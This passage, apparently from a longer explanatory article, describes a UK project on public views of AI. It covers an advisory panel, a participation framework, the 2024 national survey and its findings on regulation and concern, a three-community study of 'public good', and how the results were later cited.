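The panel advised the researchers but did not share control, and its members joined after the partners had settled the main strands of work. Their role was closer to "involve" than to "collaborate" on the scale in Field Reid's 2023 review. The members' experience probably made them better advisers, but also less typical of the public.

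Five of them later wrote Connected by Data's article *Beyond Tech Experts*. They called on the government to inform the public about AI and wanted organisations to think through design decisions with the people affected. They also defended people's right not to take part. Over the year, some of them had become more optimistic about AI and others more concerned.

### Advice for AI researchers

Patel wrote the project's framework and a workbook for teams to assess their own practice. According to RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*, the framework explains how to engage people at different stages of AI work, on a spectrum from low to high power. Like Patel's 2021 report on data stewardship, it draws on Arnstein's ladder. A team that uses the framework has to consider how much influence it is offering as well as how many people it will consult, but it doesn't have to choose the high-power end.

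The project also published a collection of recent examples and a set of slides for introducing AI to the public. Kennedy and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute held an online workshop in January 2025 to design resources like these with people who might use them.

Oman more specifically advises researchers to include people whom others overlook, check that people of different ages, languages and abilities can understand the questions, and then analyse how answers differ between groups. Some studies collect demographic data but never make this comparison.

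### The national survey

Field Reid wrote the second wave of *How do people feel about AI?*, published on 25 March 2025, with Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tvesha Sippy and Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute. She probably had a smaller part in the first wave, published in 2023. The two institutes' slides about both waves name Octavia Reeve in the acknowledgements and Octavia Field Reid among the authors.

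The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) carried out the fieldwork between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It invited 5,650 members of its randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 people, including some who don't use the internet, answered by telephone. The survey covered eight uses of AI, down from 17 in the first wave. The two new uses were general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and mental health chatbots.

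The first wave had too few ethnic minority respondents, so the researchers recruited extra Black and Asian people. They also recruited extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, then weighted the answers so that the overall figures still represented the UK. They wanted at least 380 people from each ethnic group. They reached 433 Asian people but only 198 Black people, because the panel had 353 Black members and NatCen had already invited all of them. The researchers had compared nine survey providers and chosen the one best able to reach minority groups.

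Several questions appeared in both waves.

| Answer | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make me more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |
| A procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make me more comfortable | 59% | 65% |
| Concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims | 44% | 59% |
| Worried that police facial recognition will collect and share personal information | 38% | 56% |
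| AI that detects cancer risk is beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| Accuracy matters more than an explanation | 10% | 8% |

Concern rose for all six AI uses that appeared in both waves, while people's view of the benefits hardly changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute treat these comparisons as signs of a trend, not conclusive evidence, because different people answered each time, the samples differed in make-up, and the first wave left out Northern Ireland. The 15-point rise in concern about welfare decisions is too large to be chance alone, but differences between the samples could explain part of it.

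The survey's best-known result is that 67% of people had encountered AI-related harms. The question was about online harms that "may have been AI-generated": false information, financial fraud, deepfakes, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. For each type, at least 20% were unsure whether AI was responsible. The figure shows that most people believe they have come across such material, but it is not a count of victims, because encountering a harm includes seeing a deepfake of someone else.

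Half of the public did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did. This finding partly fills a gap in the 2023 review, which had no representative survey to support its claim that the public want a say. But people can feel unrepresented without wanting to attend a citizens' assembly. Asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it. Fewer chose an oversight committee with citizen involvement (30% in England and 48% in Northern Ireland). The survey is therefore stronger evidence that people want regulation than that they want to participate.

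The extra sampling revealed differences that a national average would hide. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. In both groups, 80% considered general-purpose chatbots beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Income had a more consistent effect, with people on low incomes seeing less net benefit in most uses of AI, even when the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

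Later surveys also found strong support for regulation. In July 2025, NatCen published research by a group that included Sippy and Modhvadia but not Field Reid. About seven in ten people said laws would make them more comfortable, whatever their politics. According to TechRound, polling that the institute released in December 2025 found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This figure can't be compared with the 58% above, because people can support having a regulator without thinking it should bear most of the responsibility.

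It is easy to agree with questions like these because they present regulation without a drawback. But two-thirds of respondents to a King's College London survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

### What three communities meant by "public good"

The institute's other study, *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), reports the views of 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Politicians and companies often promise AI for the public good without defining it, so the researchers asked people what a good society was before asking where AI might fit. Eleanor O'Keeffe, the report's only named author, works in Field Reid's area of the institute.

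In each place, two community researchers recruited the participants and helped design the process. They looked for people whom those in power tend to ignore, for reasons such as poverty, disability, ethnicity or citizenship. The research combined discussion and arts-based events with interviews and observation. Relations between communities were tense in all three places when fieldwork began, a few weeks after the riots that followed the Southport murders in summer 2024.

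Participants associated the public good with fairness, social connection, and services that let people live meaningful lives. They accepted that AI mattered to the economy but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They doubted that programmes treating social problems as problems for AI to solve would achieve the public good. They also wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives.

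The institute's researchers drew four expectations from these discussions and developed them with participants at a final workshop in March 2025. The first three are that AI should support people's abilities and treat them fairly, care for the needs of communities, and take account of future generations. The fourth is that organisations should use AI only where it is necessary and effective. Few people would object to the first three, but the fourth is more restrictive because it would rule out a system that an organisation adopted mainly to appear modern.

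The researchers did not aim for a representative sample. Most participants were aged 25 to 54, and men from poorer backgrounds were hard to recruit. O'Keeffe argues that place shapes what people expect of AI, but with 47 participants in three places, researchers cannot separate the effect of place from the effect of who took part. The Belfast group, for example, included more people with experience of migration than the others.

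Her report also criticises surveys that measure only awareness or adoption, because they can treat the technology as inevitable and leave little room for what people want. The national survey let people say that a use of AI worried them or brought no benefit, but only for eight uses that the researchers had chosen. The community study let people question whether AI should be used at all.

### The Paris symposium

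In February 2025, Field Reid chaired a 55-minute plenary on participatory AI governance at the Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium. Meg Young of the American research institute Data & Society chaired the other plenary that morning, on involving people in AI development. The organisers wanted to examine what can go wrong with participation as well as how to do it, and a later panel dealt with power and resistance.

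A chair mainly introduces speakers and runs the discussion, so the role reveals little about her opinions. Tim Davies, who led Connected by Data's work on the advisory panel, gave the event's opening remarks with Pierre Noro of Sciences Po, a French university.

### Who has used the results?

The project team presented its findings in Parliament on 26 March 2025, the day after the survey came out. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, findings from the first wave had already reached the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, at a meeting on regulation. Neither event shows that the research changed a decision, and nor does the advisory panel's session with civil servants. *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, a project presentation by Oman and Cannizzaro, lists work with the Cabinet Office and the Welsh Government only as "possible".

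Other organisations have used the survey for their own purposes. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* cites research by the two institutes to show that people are more positive about well-defined uses with clear benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. The think tank wants to build trust so that Britain adopts AI faster, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute uses the survey to argue for regulation. ITI, a professional body for translators and interpreters, saw a business opportunity in the survey. Its *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025) suggests that members could become trusted advisers on when AI is appropriate. It also says that two-thirds of respondents reported AI-generated harms, but doesn't mention that many were unsure whether AI was involved.

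Patel's framework appears on a reading list by People Powered, an organisation that promotes public participation. One aim of the project was for policy documents and industry codes of practice to cite more evidence of public views. The Tony Blair Institute's report comes closest to meeting this aim, but the institute is a think tank, not a government or an AI company.
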